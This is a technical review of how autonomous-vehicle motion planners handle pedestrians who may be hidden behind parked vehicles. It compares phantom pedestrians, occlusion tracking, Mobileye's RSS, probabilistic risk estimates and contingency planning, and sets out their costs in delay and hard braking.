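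Koschi's tests don't establish how well phantom pedestrians work. The software created 211,863 phantoms during the four drives between Unterschleißheim and Munich, about seven in every planning cycle. But the test car treated its view as an unobstructed rectangle, 100 m by 60 m, so the phantoms were at the edges of that rectangle and not behind parked cars. A separate simulation included blocked views at a junction, where the software created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles. It created no phantom pedestrians because the simulation's map had no layer for pedestrians.

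### Remembering what the sensors have seen

A planner that uses only the current view has to assume the worst about every hidden area, including one its sensors showed to be empty a moment ago. But a human driver who has just looked along a side street still knows roughly what could be there when a passing lorry blocks the view.

Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, give the planner the same kind of memory. Their software starts with every possible position and speed of a hidden vehicle, divided into cells 0.2 m long and 1 m/s wide. At each step it moves and enlarges the cells to allow for the strongest possible acceleration and braking. It then deletes every cell in the area now in view, because a vehicle there would be visible. Fast vehicles are ruled out first, since they would already have come into view. *Integrating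 occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) uses the same reasoning to lower the assumed top speed of hidden vehicles over time.

In a simulated merge onto a main road, the hidden set had almost disappeared after about 3.5 s. At a junction where a slow vehicle blocked the view, this took about 2.5 s. In both cases, the car braked less than one that always assumed the worst. Wang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 hidden vehicles with random accelerations, and the remaining cells covered every vehicle that was still hidden. This tests the software more than the assumptions, because the simulated vehicles obeyed the same limits that the software used.

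The improvement depends on seeing both ends of the hidden area. If one end is out of view, new vehicles could enter there at any speed, and the result is no better than assuming the worst case. This makes the method hard to apply to pedestrians, because the space between two parked vans is usually open to the pavement, and people may also get out of the vans. Wang and colleagues tested only vehicles that follow a lane and never reverse. They leave pedestrians, who can turn in any direction, to future work.

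*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) uses a grid, which suits pedestrians better because it lets them move in any direction. The software starts by assuming that every hidden square might contain someone. At each step, it spreads this possibility to the squares a person could have reached and clears the squares now in view. If the speed bound is 2 m/s and the nearest place a person could have come from is 3 m away, a patch that the car has seen to be empty stays clear for 1.5 s after it goes out of sight. A car at 30 km/h covers 12.5 m in that time, which is often far enough to get past.

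Memory can also make the acceleration limit useful again. Suppose the car has just seen that the pavement is empty, and the only space it couldn't see is a pocket 1 m across. Anyone in the pocket has had at most about 1 m to speed up. With an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², they will come out at no more than about 2 m/s, even if their top speed is much higher. For a pocket half a metre across, the figure is 1.4 m/s.

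The reduction is smaller on real streets. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) sampled possible hidden positions for vehicles and pedestrians in eight scenes from Waymo's published driving data. They kept a position only if someone could have reached it without passing through space the car had seen to be empty. Using 20 earlier frames instead of one removed 21.67% of the pedestrian positions and 18.45% of all positions. Pedestrian positions were easier to rule out because people move slowly, so anyone now hidden was probably close by a moment earlier and may have been in view.

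The overall reduction ranged from 4.57% to 35.44% across scenes and was smallest where the same objects, such as a row of parked cars, kept blocking the view. In every scene, most of the hidden positions remained, so memory can reduce the need to slow down but rarely removes it. The method also tries only a limited number of past movements for each position, so it could discard a place where someone really is. That would be unacceptable in a planner meant to provide a guarantee. *From Shadows to Safety* (Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, 2025) combines tracking with phantoms that behave in different ways, but so far only in simulation.

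Memory also matters when someone the car has already seen goes out of sight. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a planner, trained on driving data, that drops a road user from its model as soon as another vehicle hides them, then plans a path that crosses theirs. A version that keeps the hidden road user in its model leaves more room. A planner with a speed bound can keep track of a hidden person by expanding the set of positions they could occupy, starting from their last measurement, until they reappear.

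### Slowing before the view closes

Even with a good estimate of who might be hidden, a car can respond badly if it waits for its safety check to fail. Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car driving at about 50 km/h towards the crest of a hill, where its view shortened from 50 m to 15 m. One of the three planners they compared ignored what it couldn't see and was unable to stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. Another had a safety check for hidden vehicles. It kept its speed for two seconds and then braked as hard as in an emergency, whether or not a vehicle was there. When the road turned out to be empty, it accelerated sharply until the check stopped it again.

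The third planner worked out how its view would change and chose a path that would still pass the check later on. It slowed early and smoothly, and could still stop when a vehicle appeared. The simulation had one lane, perfect detection and no pedestrians, but the same reasoning applies to a row of parked cars, whose blind spots a planner can often anticipate from a distance. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise turn the reachable sets of phantom vehicles into speed limits that change as the car moves. They tested their planner in simulation and with real vehicles at junctions with blocked views.

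Many newer systems learn to drive from examples and have no explicit phantom or speed bound. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether two such systems could learn to expect a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. They added parked vehicles and pedestrians to reconstructions of real streets, so that each pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 s before a collision. With 1.1 s left, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6.5 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at 28 km/h or less.

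The systems planned collision-free paths in 26% and 39% of the test scenarios before the extra training, and in 58% and 77% afterwards. They had mostly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, and their braking after the pedestrian appeared improved much less. The extra training also included matching scenes without a pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left those scenes out, the collision-free rate rose to 94%, but only because the system braked indiscriminately.

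On a full-size car, the better of the two systems passed safely in four runs out of five, compared with one in five before training. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the better system still planned a collision in almost a quarter of the simulated scenarios. This kind of learned caution could make a car slow more smoothly, but a guarantee would still require a separate check against a phantom pedestrian.

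## When to assume less than the worst

A planner that assumes a child is about to run out from behind every parked van can slow the vehicle to a crawl for the whole length of an ordinary street. If this is too slow, a developer can let the planner rely on right of way, account for how likely anyone is to step out, or drive for the likely case while ensuring that the vehicle can still stop safely. These choices weaken the safety guarantee by very different amounts.

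### Relying on right of way

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's formal rules, starts from what a careful driver may reasonably expect of others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a car park into a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where the driver can't see traffic from the left. A planner that allowed for someone coming at 150 km/h might never pull out, so they suggest assuming that nobody drives faster than 60 km/h, twice the limit. The car can then edge out slowly enough to be safe against anything up to that speed, and if a faster car hits it, the faster driver is responsible.

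This is still a speed bound, plus a rule about who is to blame when someone exceeds it. For pedestrians, RSS goes further and relies on them to stop or give way. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to crash types catalogued by the US road-safety agency, works through several examples.

A person standing on a residential street has priority, and the car must allow for them setting off in any direction. But RSS assumes they will also react to the car. They may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, then brake at the same rate. They cover 0.25 m while speeding up and another 0.25 m while slowing down, so the car has to be able to stay at least 0.5 m away.

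The person at the kerb in the opening example is 2 m from the car's path, so under this rule the car doesn't have to slow down. A planner with a speed bound of 2 m/s would limit the car to 23 km/h, because it doesn't assume the person will stop.

The planner repeats the check as the person moves. If they accelerate towards the road at 2 m/s², after half a second they may no longer be able to stop short of the car's path, and the car must respond. They will reach the path 0.9 s later. With a half-second response time and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the car is certain to avoid them only if it was travelling at 19 km/h or less. A faster car may hit them even though it followed the rule.

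RSS assumes that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, so a car with priority may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car can still stop, it has to brake, because right of way is "given, not taken". If they step out too late for the car to stop, it isn't responsible. At 50 km/h, the car needs 21.8 m to stop. If someone entered its path 10 m ahead, it would hit them at about 45 km/h.

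Mobileye also gives cars priority on some roads with pavements, where it considers drivers shouldn't have to worry about a pedestrian suddenly running out. A residential street with a pavement seems to fit both descriptions, so the developer has to decide, street by street, whether a person standing on the pavement should affect the car's speed. Koschi's traffic rules for reachable sets involve a similar assumption, but the planner drops it once the person can no longer stop before the kerb.

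### The hidden child and the 15 m figure

Another of Mobileye's examples is a pedestrian running on a residential street at 10 km/h, or about 2.7 m/s. Mobileye puts this person's stopping distance at roughly 15 m, using the same half-second response and the same 2 m/s² for acceleration and braking. Those values actually give

2.7 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + (2.7 + 2 × 0.5)² / (2 × 2) = 1.35 + 0.25 + 3.42 = 5.0 m

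The published figure of 15 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give, is three times too large. The runner would need 15 m only if they braked at about 0.5 m/s² or took just over 1.5 s to respond.

The error matters because Mobileye uses the figure in its main argument against assuming the worst about hidden children:

- A front-facing camera first sees a child running out from between parked cars when the car is less than 0.3 m from the child's route.
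- The child needs 15 m to stop, which is more than the width of the street, so the car can't count on the child stopping.
- The car therefore has to be able to stop within 0.3 m.
- At 1 m/s it needs more than 0.4 m, so it has to drive more slowly than that, even if it passes 5 m from the parked cars.

Mobileye calls slowing for the worst case too defensive and unlike normal human driving. If a child is 5 m from the car's path and needs 5.0 m to stop, the child would stop almost exactly at the edge of that path. The argument that the child cannot stop in time therefore depends on a couple of centimetres at that distance, and it fails with slightly more room. It still holds at 1 or 2 m.

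The argument also omits the possibility that the car passes first. A child running at 2.7 m/s needs 1.85 s to cover 5 m, and a car that is 0.3 m from the child's route will be past long before then. Under the stop-or-pass formula, the car could travel at 63 km/h if it responds in half a second, or 40 km/h if it responds in one second. Graubohm and colleagues reproduced Mobileye's result in their own model by assuming very high pedestrian speeds, but 10 km/h is not especially fast for a running child.

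Mobileye's complaint is fair close to parked cars. In Graubohm and colleagues' calculation, the limit fell below 1 m/s at a clearance of 1 m, even when the person was assumed only to walk. Assuming the full worst case is therefore a serious problem on narrow streets, but much less of one where the car has room to move over.

### Testing for responsibility instead

In place of the worst case, Mobileye proposes a test of whether a car is responsible for hitting a pedestrian who was hidden. Provided that it was not already driving unreasonably fast for the road, the car is not responsible if both of these are true:

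- From the moment the pedestrian comes into view, it doesn't accelerate during its response time, and it then brakes until it stops or hits them.
- Its average speed between that moment and the impact is lower than the pedestrian's.

Both averages cover the same period, so the second condition means that the car must have travelled less far than the pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work out the speed at which a car is sure to pass the test, which is the speed from which it can stop within a distance equal to the lateral gap.

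With a half-second response and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the test compares with the stop-or-pass rule as follows:

| Lateral gap | Speed that always passes the test | Fastest pedestrian for whom the car will already have stopped | Stop-or-pass speed for a child at 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6 km/h | 1.3 m/s | 0 |
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 2.2 m/s | 10 km/h |
| 3 m | 14 km/h | 2.8 m/s | 27 km/h |
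| 5 m | 20 km/h | 3.7 m/s | 60 km/h |

The calculation doesn't use a pedestrian speed, but it implies one that changes with the gap, as the third column shows. At a gap of 1 m, the car stops in time only for someone moving at 1.3 m/s or less, which is slower than the dummy in official tests. The car could still be moving at up to 6 km/h when it hits a running child. At 5 m, the calculation is much stricter than it needs to be for the same child, because it leaves out the possibility that the car passes first.

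Compulsory braking also prevents a car from keeping its speed to pass ahead of a road user, even when that is the only way to avoid a collision. With a 2 m gap, a car travelling at 10 km/h and 1.9 m from the route of a child running at 2.8 m/s would just get past if it kept its speed, but if it brakes as the test requires, it hits the child at about 4 km/h.

Graubohm and colleagues object that the test may itself require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas, even before anyone appears. They find this hard to reconcile with Mobileye's complaint about defensive driving. With their one-second response time, the permitted speed at a 1 m gap is 3.4 km/h, which is slower than the 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) that Mobileye rejected.

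Their other, more fundamental objection is that RSS is designed mainly to rule out responsibility, and its developers don't disclose how they assess the risk that remains. Suppose two children come out of the same gap, one walking and one running, and identical cars hit them at the same speed. Under RSS, the car that hit the walking child may be responsible and the other car not, although the injuries could be the same. Mobileye believes that automated cars following RSS would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human drivers. Even if that is right, a city couldn't tell from it how many pedestrians such cars would hit.

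Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, similarly criticize planners that define safety in terms of blame. They consider it a major flaw that these planners don't compensate for other people's mistakes. This slightly overstates the flaw in RSS, which does require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. But RSS doesn't require the car to slow down in advance for every mistake that could lead to an unavoidable crash.

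A later version of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' paper instead limits how fast a planner must assume that hidden road users are moving sideways, and lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut in front of it. The car then doesn't have to creep past the van. But the speed bound was meant to protect the child who runs out from behind the van, and this version lets the planner treat that event as unreasonable. The limits depend on the place and on who has priority, and the paper gives no values for them.

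### Whom a driver may trust

Human drivers already rely on assumptions like these. In Germany, the principle of trust allows drivers to assume to some extent that others will follow traffic rules, so they don't have to expect someone on the pavement to run into the road. Graubohm and colleagues note that the principle covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement.

The traffic regulations published by Germany's justice ministry, the Bundesministerium der Justiz, set a much stricter standard for protecting children, older people and people in need of help. Drivers must rule out any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Read literally, this is close to a worst-case rule. The same section also forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that it holds up traffic. A developer who applies the first rule beside every parked car may violate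 the second.

Austria has written the principle of trust into statute. The version on the legal website JUSLINE makes exceptions for children, for people with impaired sight who carry a white stick or wear a yellow armband, for people with obvious physical impairments, and for anyone whose behaviour shows that they can't judge the dangers of traffic.

A planner that relied on the principle would need sensors that could recognise all these people from a distance. If it can't tell whether a short figure is a ten-year-old or a small adult, it has to assume the figure is a child. It can't classify someone hidden behind a van at all. Trust could therefore justify a lower speed bound for an adult in plain view, but it gives little support for ignoring a child who may be hidden.

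The type of obstruction can matter too. In *Schadensersatzanspruch einer Autofahrerin nach Verkehrsunfall im Zusammenhang mit Kollision mit Müllcontainer* (2023), a case about a driver who collided with a refuse bin, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered how much lateral distance drivers passing a refuse truck need to avoid endangering someone who suddenly steps out from in front of or behind it. A person hidden there may well be an adult, but a refuse truck at work is a strong clue that someone is about to appear.

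### Weighing the chance that someone steps out

A speed bound doesn't account for such clues, so a vehicle that relies on one slows as much for a van that has been parked all night as for a refuse truck at work. A planner that estimates probabilities can slow down for the truck and drive normally past the van.

In its simplest form, the planner slows down when

p × C > D

where p is the chance that slowing down will prevent a collision, C is the cost of the collision and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose that slowing for a parked van costs four seconds, and that the developer treats a collision as being as bad as a year of delay. The planner then slows only where p is above about 1 in 8 million. If a developer chose ten years instead, the threshold would be 1 in 80 million. The choice of C is a decision about acceptable risk, just as the choice of a speed bound is.

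A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends this reasoning to a series of decisions. Someone may or may not be there, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible situation and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over time.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, built a planner of this kind for a car approaching a crossing partly hidden by a large stationary vehicle. The planner could set the car's speed from 0 to 100% of the desired speed in steps of 10%. Its observations were how much of the road the sensors couldn't see and whether a detector had found a pedestrian. The planner gained 100 points for reaching the end of the route, lost 50 for failing to yield to someone on the crossing, and lost 5 for driving faster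 than 6 m/s when it couldn't see whether anyone was crossing.

In a simulation with a pedestrian hidden behind the vehicle, this planner slowed the car to about 2 m/s and brought it too close behind the obstruction to steer round it. A much simpler controller, which slowed the car in proportion to the unseen area, got past but then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

The POMDP planner got stuck partly because its model of its own detector was crude. In that model, a detection was only somewhat more likely when a pedestrian was present, so failing to detect anyone barely reduced the estimated risk. The steering software also didn't look as far ahead at low speed, and at 2 m/s it could no longer find a way round. These are preliminary results for one crossing, but they show that a planner using probabilities can be just as overcautious as one assuming the worst.

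### Estimating the risk from what the car can see

Keeping track of probabilities for many possible situations takes a lot of computing. Koç and colleagues avoid this by using five numbers to estimate directly the chance that a pedestrian will emerge: the number of parked cars nearby, the number of visible pedestrians, and the distances to the nearest crossing, parked car and visible pedestrian. Their software multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability.

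The car's response also depends on how far away the risk is. An area calls for more caution if the car couldn't stop before reaching it even with full braking than if it could stop, but only by braking harder than is comfortable. If the car can still stop comfortably, the planner doesn't need to act yet. Depending on the risk, the car drives at the speed limit or at one of two lower speeds. It yields to pedestrians it can see, and brakes hard in an emergency.

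Koç and colleagues simulated a 96 m stretch of road with randomly placed parked cars and pedestrians, most of them hidden, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. They compared their planner with three simpler ones that ignored hidden areas but used the same rules for yielding:

| Planner | Successful runs, moderately busy street | Successful runs, very busy street |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 30 km/h | 652 | 664 |
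| 30 km/h, slowing to 10 km/h near a crossing | 856 | 870 |
| Steady 20 km/h | 916 | 956 |
| Emergence estimate | 986 | 988 |

Driving at a steady 20 km/h worked better than slowing to 10 km/h only near crossings, presumably because many of the pedestrians came out elsewhere. The planner with the emergence estimate also braked more gently on average and spent less time in emergency braking.

Even so, it failed in 14 of the 1,000 runs on the moderately busy street, or about once every 7 km. Real cars would do much better, because the simulated street was so much more crowded than a real one that the car had to yield about 11 times in 96 m. But a planner with a valid speed bound should have no frontal collisions with people who stay within the bound. Koç and colleagues did not test such a planner or report travel times, so their results don't show how much time the estimate saves or how much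 it reduces safety.

The simulated pedestrians mostly walked. Their speeds followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s, so only about 1.5% of them reached 2.8 m/s, the speed of a running child. Among people who run out from between parked cars, the share could be much higher.

### When the estimate is wrong

Koç and colleagues chose the weights in their formula by judgement and acknowledge that better ones may exist. They also describe proofs of safety based on limits to people's movement as ill-defined, because the limits may be too conservative in some cases and not representative in others. That criticism is fair for a badly chosen speed bound. But a single person exceeding a bound shows the developer that it is wrong, whereas one child running out doesn't show whether the estimated chance should have been 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million.

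Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. To show at the 95% confidence level that fewer than 1 in 8 million passes would lead to a collision, a developer would need about 24 million recorded passes without a collision, all past similar vehicles on similar streets. If the planner estimates 1 in 20 million where the true chance is 1 in 2 million, the car will keep its speed where it should slow down by the developer's own values. Every car in the fleet will make the same mistake each time it passes that place.

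Missing information can also lower the estimated risk. When Koç and colleagues' planner can't observe a clue, it sets the number of parked cars or pedestrians to zero and the distance to the nearest one to the maximum. It therefore treats what it can't see as absent, whereas a planner that uses phantom pedestrians assumes someone is hidden there. If a child were behind the only van on an otherwise empty street, Koç and colleagues' planner would have few clues to the danger.

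Nyberg and colleagues point out that POMDP solvers fast enough to run in a moving car rely on sampling possible futures and struggle to handle rare events safely. If a child runs out in 1 in 10,000 futures and the planner samples 1,000 at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the child. In that case, the planner will choose the same speed as if there were no risk, however large a penalty the developer has set for a collision. Sampling dangerous futures more often can help, but only with dangers the developer has thought of.

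Some planners use probabilities or learned behaviour for efficiency and leave safety to a separate check. In *Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians*, Jekl, Dabčević and colleagues (2025) trained one component by trial and error to reduce travel time and to decide how often the car or the pedestrian goes first at crossings without signals. A supervisor then adjusts the speed to avoid collisions, using statistical data on how pedestrians move. This limits the harm that a badly trained component can do, but because the supervisor relies on statistics, it may not protect someone who moves faster than the people in the data.

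### Driving for the likely case with a stop in reserve

Contingency planning uses a forecast to choose how the car normally drives, and uses the worst case to check that it can still escape. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planning does this for people the sensors can see. In July 2026, Nyberg and colleagues published an extension that covers hidden road users and checks several future steps instead of only the next one.

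Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles. From the car's current state, it samples a range of speeds that the car could aim for and extends each resulting path by one step, then repeats this from the end of each path. A path stays in the tree only if it meets two conditions:

- Hope: the car won't hit anyone if visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area.
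- Prepare: at the end of the step, the car still has a fail-safe plan that avoids everyone's reachable set, including those of people who may be hidden.

To keep the tree small, the planner groups the remaining paths by speed and keeps only the path with the lowest penalty in each group. The penalty rises with jerk and with any departure from the desired speed. After the last step, the planner picks the remaining path with the lowest penalty. If no path remains, the car carries out the fail-safe plan it checked in the previous cycle.

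The forecast also covers what the sensors will be able to see. In the hopeful future, the car moves forward and the newly visible space turns out to be empty, so the planner can remove that space from the hidden area in its later steps. Beside a parked van, the planner could plan for the car to slow down until it can see past the van's front and then speed up again. The car has already checked that it can brake if a child does appear.

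Looking ahead in this way doesn't let the car go any faster when its view is worst. In Nyberg and colleagues' hill-crest simulation, the car's target speed was 54 km/h and its view shrank to 15 m. Its fail-safe plan was to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s. It could therefore stop for a stationary vehicle at the edge of its view only if it was travelling at 41 km/h or less. At 54 km/h it would need 25.5 m to stop and would hit the vehicle at about 37 km/h.

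Planning ahead gave a better ride than a last-moment safety check, without changing the guarantee. The 0.2 s delay is much shorter than the 0.5 to 1 s used elsewhere. With a 1 s delay, the car would have to slow to 30 km/h at the crest.

The guarantee depends on the usual conditions: the vehicle starts in a safe state, the reachable sets cover everything other road users might do, and the sensors detect everything in direct view. Nyberg and colleagues also use traffic rules to limit the reachable sets, and they guarantee safety only when hidden road users obey those rules. If a developer's rules assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the planner will account for a hidden car but not for a child running into the road.

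Braking is always the right way to avoid a stationary vehicle in a single lane, but it may not be the right way to avoid a pedestrian. If emergency braking is the only fail-safe plan, the car can pass the person at the kerb at no more than 12 km/h, instead of 23 km/h, because it must be able to stop before the person could reach its path. To keep the higher speed, the planner would need a second fail-safe plan in which the car holds its speed and passes before the person could reach its path.

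Schratter, Watzenig and Hartmann (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply similar reasoning to pedestrians behind parked cars. They consider it unacceptable for an automated vehicle to pass obstacles very slowly. Their planner chooses a speed based on what the sensors can detect and which collisions the car's emergency system could still avoid by braking or swerving, so the car can pass parked cars less cautiously. They tested it on scenarios from Euro NCAP's test protocol, but the child dummy in those tests moves only at walking speed, so success is little evidence that the system would avoid a running child.

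Nyberg and colleagues plan to replace their single forecast with several, weighted by learned probabilities. A wrong probability could make the car slow too late for a comfortable ride or speed up too soon, but the car would still have a checked stop. They also suggest using a learned approximation of the safety check for later steps, while keeping the exact check for the current one. An error in the approximation could make the ride less comfortable, but the car would still only carry out steps that have a checked escape.

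### The same child under each approach

Suppose a child runs out at 2.8 m/s from a hidden spot 2 m from the car's path, on a street with a 30 km/h limit. With a half-second response and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Car's speed as it passes | Worst frontal impact | What the developer can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bound of 2.8 m/s, stop or pass | 10 km/h | none | no frontal collision with anyone who stays within the bound |
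| RSS responsibility test | 10 km/h | 5 km/h | the car will not be responsible |
| RSS, assuming that nobody cuts in | 30 km/h | about 25 km/h | no collision if everyone follows the rules |
| Probability estimate | 10 to 30 km/h, depending on the estimate | up to about 25 km/h | lowest expected cost, if the probabilities and costs are right |
| Contingency planning with the same bound, braking only | 5 km/h | none | same as the speed bound |
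| Contingency planning with the same bound, braking or passing | 10 km/h | none | same as the speed bound |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if everyone follows RSS, even with hidden areas. The result is useful for a street full of automated cars, because developers can program them to comply. It doesn't cover a four-year-old chasing a ball, who can't be relied on to follow RSS.

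If the child runs at 4 m/s instead, the speed bound fails as well, and the car may hit the child at 10 km/h, which is still a much gentler impact than at 30 km/h. Slowing down for one bound therefore also limits the harm to people who exceed it, whereas a car that relies on right of way or a low probability may still be travelling at the speed limit when the child appears.

Of the three alternatives, only contingency planning keeps the original guarantee, because its prepare condition still uses the original speed bound. A developer who wants the car to pass the van faster than 10 km/h still has to lower that bound, find more room or accept some risk of hitting the child.

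## What conservative bounds cost

The first drawback of keeping the full speed bound is delay. On the street Graubohm and colleagues studied, allowing for hidden people lengthened a trip from 16.8 s to 29.1 s, or to 76.0 s under extreme assumptions. Other studies have measured the delay in different settings, and in some of them the vehicle never got through.

### Delay

Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared three planners in a driving simulator. The first ignored hidden areas. The second used Koschi and Althoff's method, which assumes every phantom road user is really there. The third, their own, estimates how easily phantoms could reach each part of the route and lowers the speed limit there accordingly, but never below a fixed minimum. They ran five scenarios 500 times each, all with a road user coming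 out of a hidden area.

| Scenario | Ignoring hidden areas | Park and colleagues' planner | Worst-case planner | Worst-case runs that froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 s, 15.8% collisions | 20.6 s, 6.0% | 31.5 s, none | 70% |
| 2 | 15.0 s, 0.6% | 16.8 s, 0.2% | 27.3 s, none | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.8 s, 8.6% | 13.0 s, 1.4% | 21.6 s, none | none |
| 4 | 11.1 s, 1.2% | 17.4 s, 0.4% | 27.6 s, none | none |
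| 5 | 12.6 s, 24.0% | 13.8 s, 10.0% | 30.3 s, none | 97.8% |

In scenario 3, the third planner, which accepts some collisions, took 1.48 times as long to cross an intersection and reduced collisions by a factor of about six. These are the figures in the paper's summary. The worst-case planner took 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as the one that ignored hidden areas. Its times in scenarios 1 and 5 are hard to interpret because a car that freezes has no crossing time.

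The worst-case planner had no collisions, but the simulated pedestrians moved at 4 to 6 km/h, so the result doesn't show how it would handle runners. The design also understates the delay needed to prevent a collision. In scenario 5, which has hidden pedestrians, Park and colleagues' planner lost 1.2 s per run and prevented a collision in 14% of runs, or one collision for every 8.6 s of delay. Real cars would lose time on every pass, whether or not anyone was there. If someone came out on one pass in 100,000 and the delay per pass stayed the same, preventing each collision would take about ten days of total delay.

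For a plain speed bound, the clearest measurements come from robots. Liu and colleagues simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s crossing a 24 m by 30 m hall among 25 or 60 walking people. They compared their reachable sets, which start from each person's measured velocity, with two simpler models. One was a standard safety zone of fixed size around the robot. The other assumed that anyone might move at full speed in any direction. The robot's average speeds, in metres per second, were:

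| Robot's direction and number of people | Full speed in any direction | Standard safety zone | Sets based on measured velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the flow, 25 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| across it, 25 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| against it, 25 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| with the flow, 60 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| across it, 60 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| against it, 60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Liu and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 times from the tighter sets. The robot never hit anyone while moving under any of the three models, but the test was easy because the simulated people walked and tried to avoid it. The gain also depends on the study's low acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s².

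### When no move is permitted

At 0.05 m/s, the robot needed almost nine minutes to cover 23 m. A car in a crowd also makes slow progress, because the reachable sets of the people around it grow until they join up.

Suppose people are standing along both sides of a street, 4 m apart and 2 m from the car's path, and the speed bound is 2 m/s. After one second, each person's disc touches the edge of the path. After 1.4 s, neighbouring discs have met along that edge, so no point on it is certain to be clear. Any plan in which the car is still moving then may fail the check.

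The stop-or-pass rule allowed 23 km/h past one person at this distance, but it can fail with two. Say one person is 6 m ahead and another 7 m ahead, and both step out together. With a half-second response and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s²:

- if the car brakes at once, it needs 6.5 m to stop and hits the first person
- if it holds its speed, it reaches the second person's route after 1.08 s, just too late to pass
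- if it passes the first person and brakes as early as that allows, it needs 7.2 m and hits the second

To be safe wherever people stand, the car must be able to stop before any of them could reach its path, which limits it to 12 km/h. When someone is within 1 m of its path, no speed above zero is safe. Outside a school at the end of the day, someone may always be that close, so the car may have to stay stopped.

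Park and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum speed. Their car never froze, but in scenario 5 it hit the pedestrian in one run out of ten.

Human drivers also keep moving when pedestrians are around. Jiang, Worrall and Shan (2021), in *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?*, analysed recordings of a person driving a small electric vehicle around the University of Sydney's campus. In spaces shared with pedestrians, the average speed was 14.7 km/h with up to two people in view and 8.5 km/h with nine or more. On ordinary campus roads, the average barely changed, from 20.0 to 18.8 km/h. The driver presumably relied on people to make way, which a worst-case planner can't do. These speeds are a useful guide to what passengers and pedestrians are used to, but they don't show that the driver could have stopped for someone who stepped out.

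### Hard braking and rear-end collisions

A planner that slows early for a speed bound should need to brake hard less often. Park and colleagues scored discomfort by how far and for how long acceleration or braking exceeded 4 m/s². In scenario 5, the worst-case planner scored about one-fifteenth as much as the planner that ignored hidden areas. The guarantee still relies on the car braking as hard as it can when someone steps out, or when the sensors wrongly report that someone has.

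Such stops can injure the people inside. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the news site TechCrunch, based on records from the US workplace safety regulator. TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and at Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox in 2024 and 2025, mostly sprains, whiplash and similar injuries from sudden braking and swerving. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work.

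Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, adds that a contractor employing Waymo's testers reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. At least two of those followed hard braking for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars stopping for road debris that didn't exist, or because an internal fault had shut down the whole driving system. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

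None of these accounts connects the stops to speed bounds. False detections and system shutdowns can cause abrupt braking with any planner. Braking for the children may have been correct, in which case the injury resulted from avoiding a collision with them. A lower approach speed would have shortened the stop but might not have made it gentler.

Sudden braking also endangers whoever is behind. Consider a driver who is following 0.7 s behind an automated car, takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 km/h when the car brakes at 6.5 m/s², the driver hits it at about 21 km/h. If both are travelling at 10 km/h, the driver hits it at 10 km/h, before starting to brake.

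In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation after motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly (The Washington Times, 2024). Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and the regulator later closed the case, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (凤凰网, 2026).

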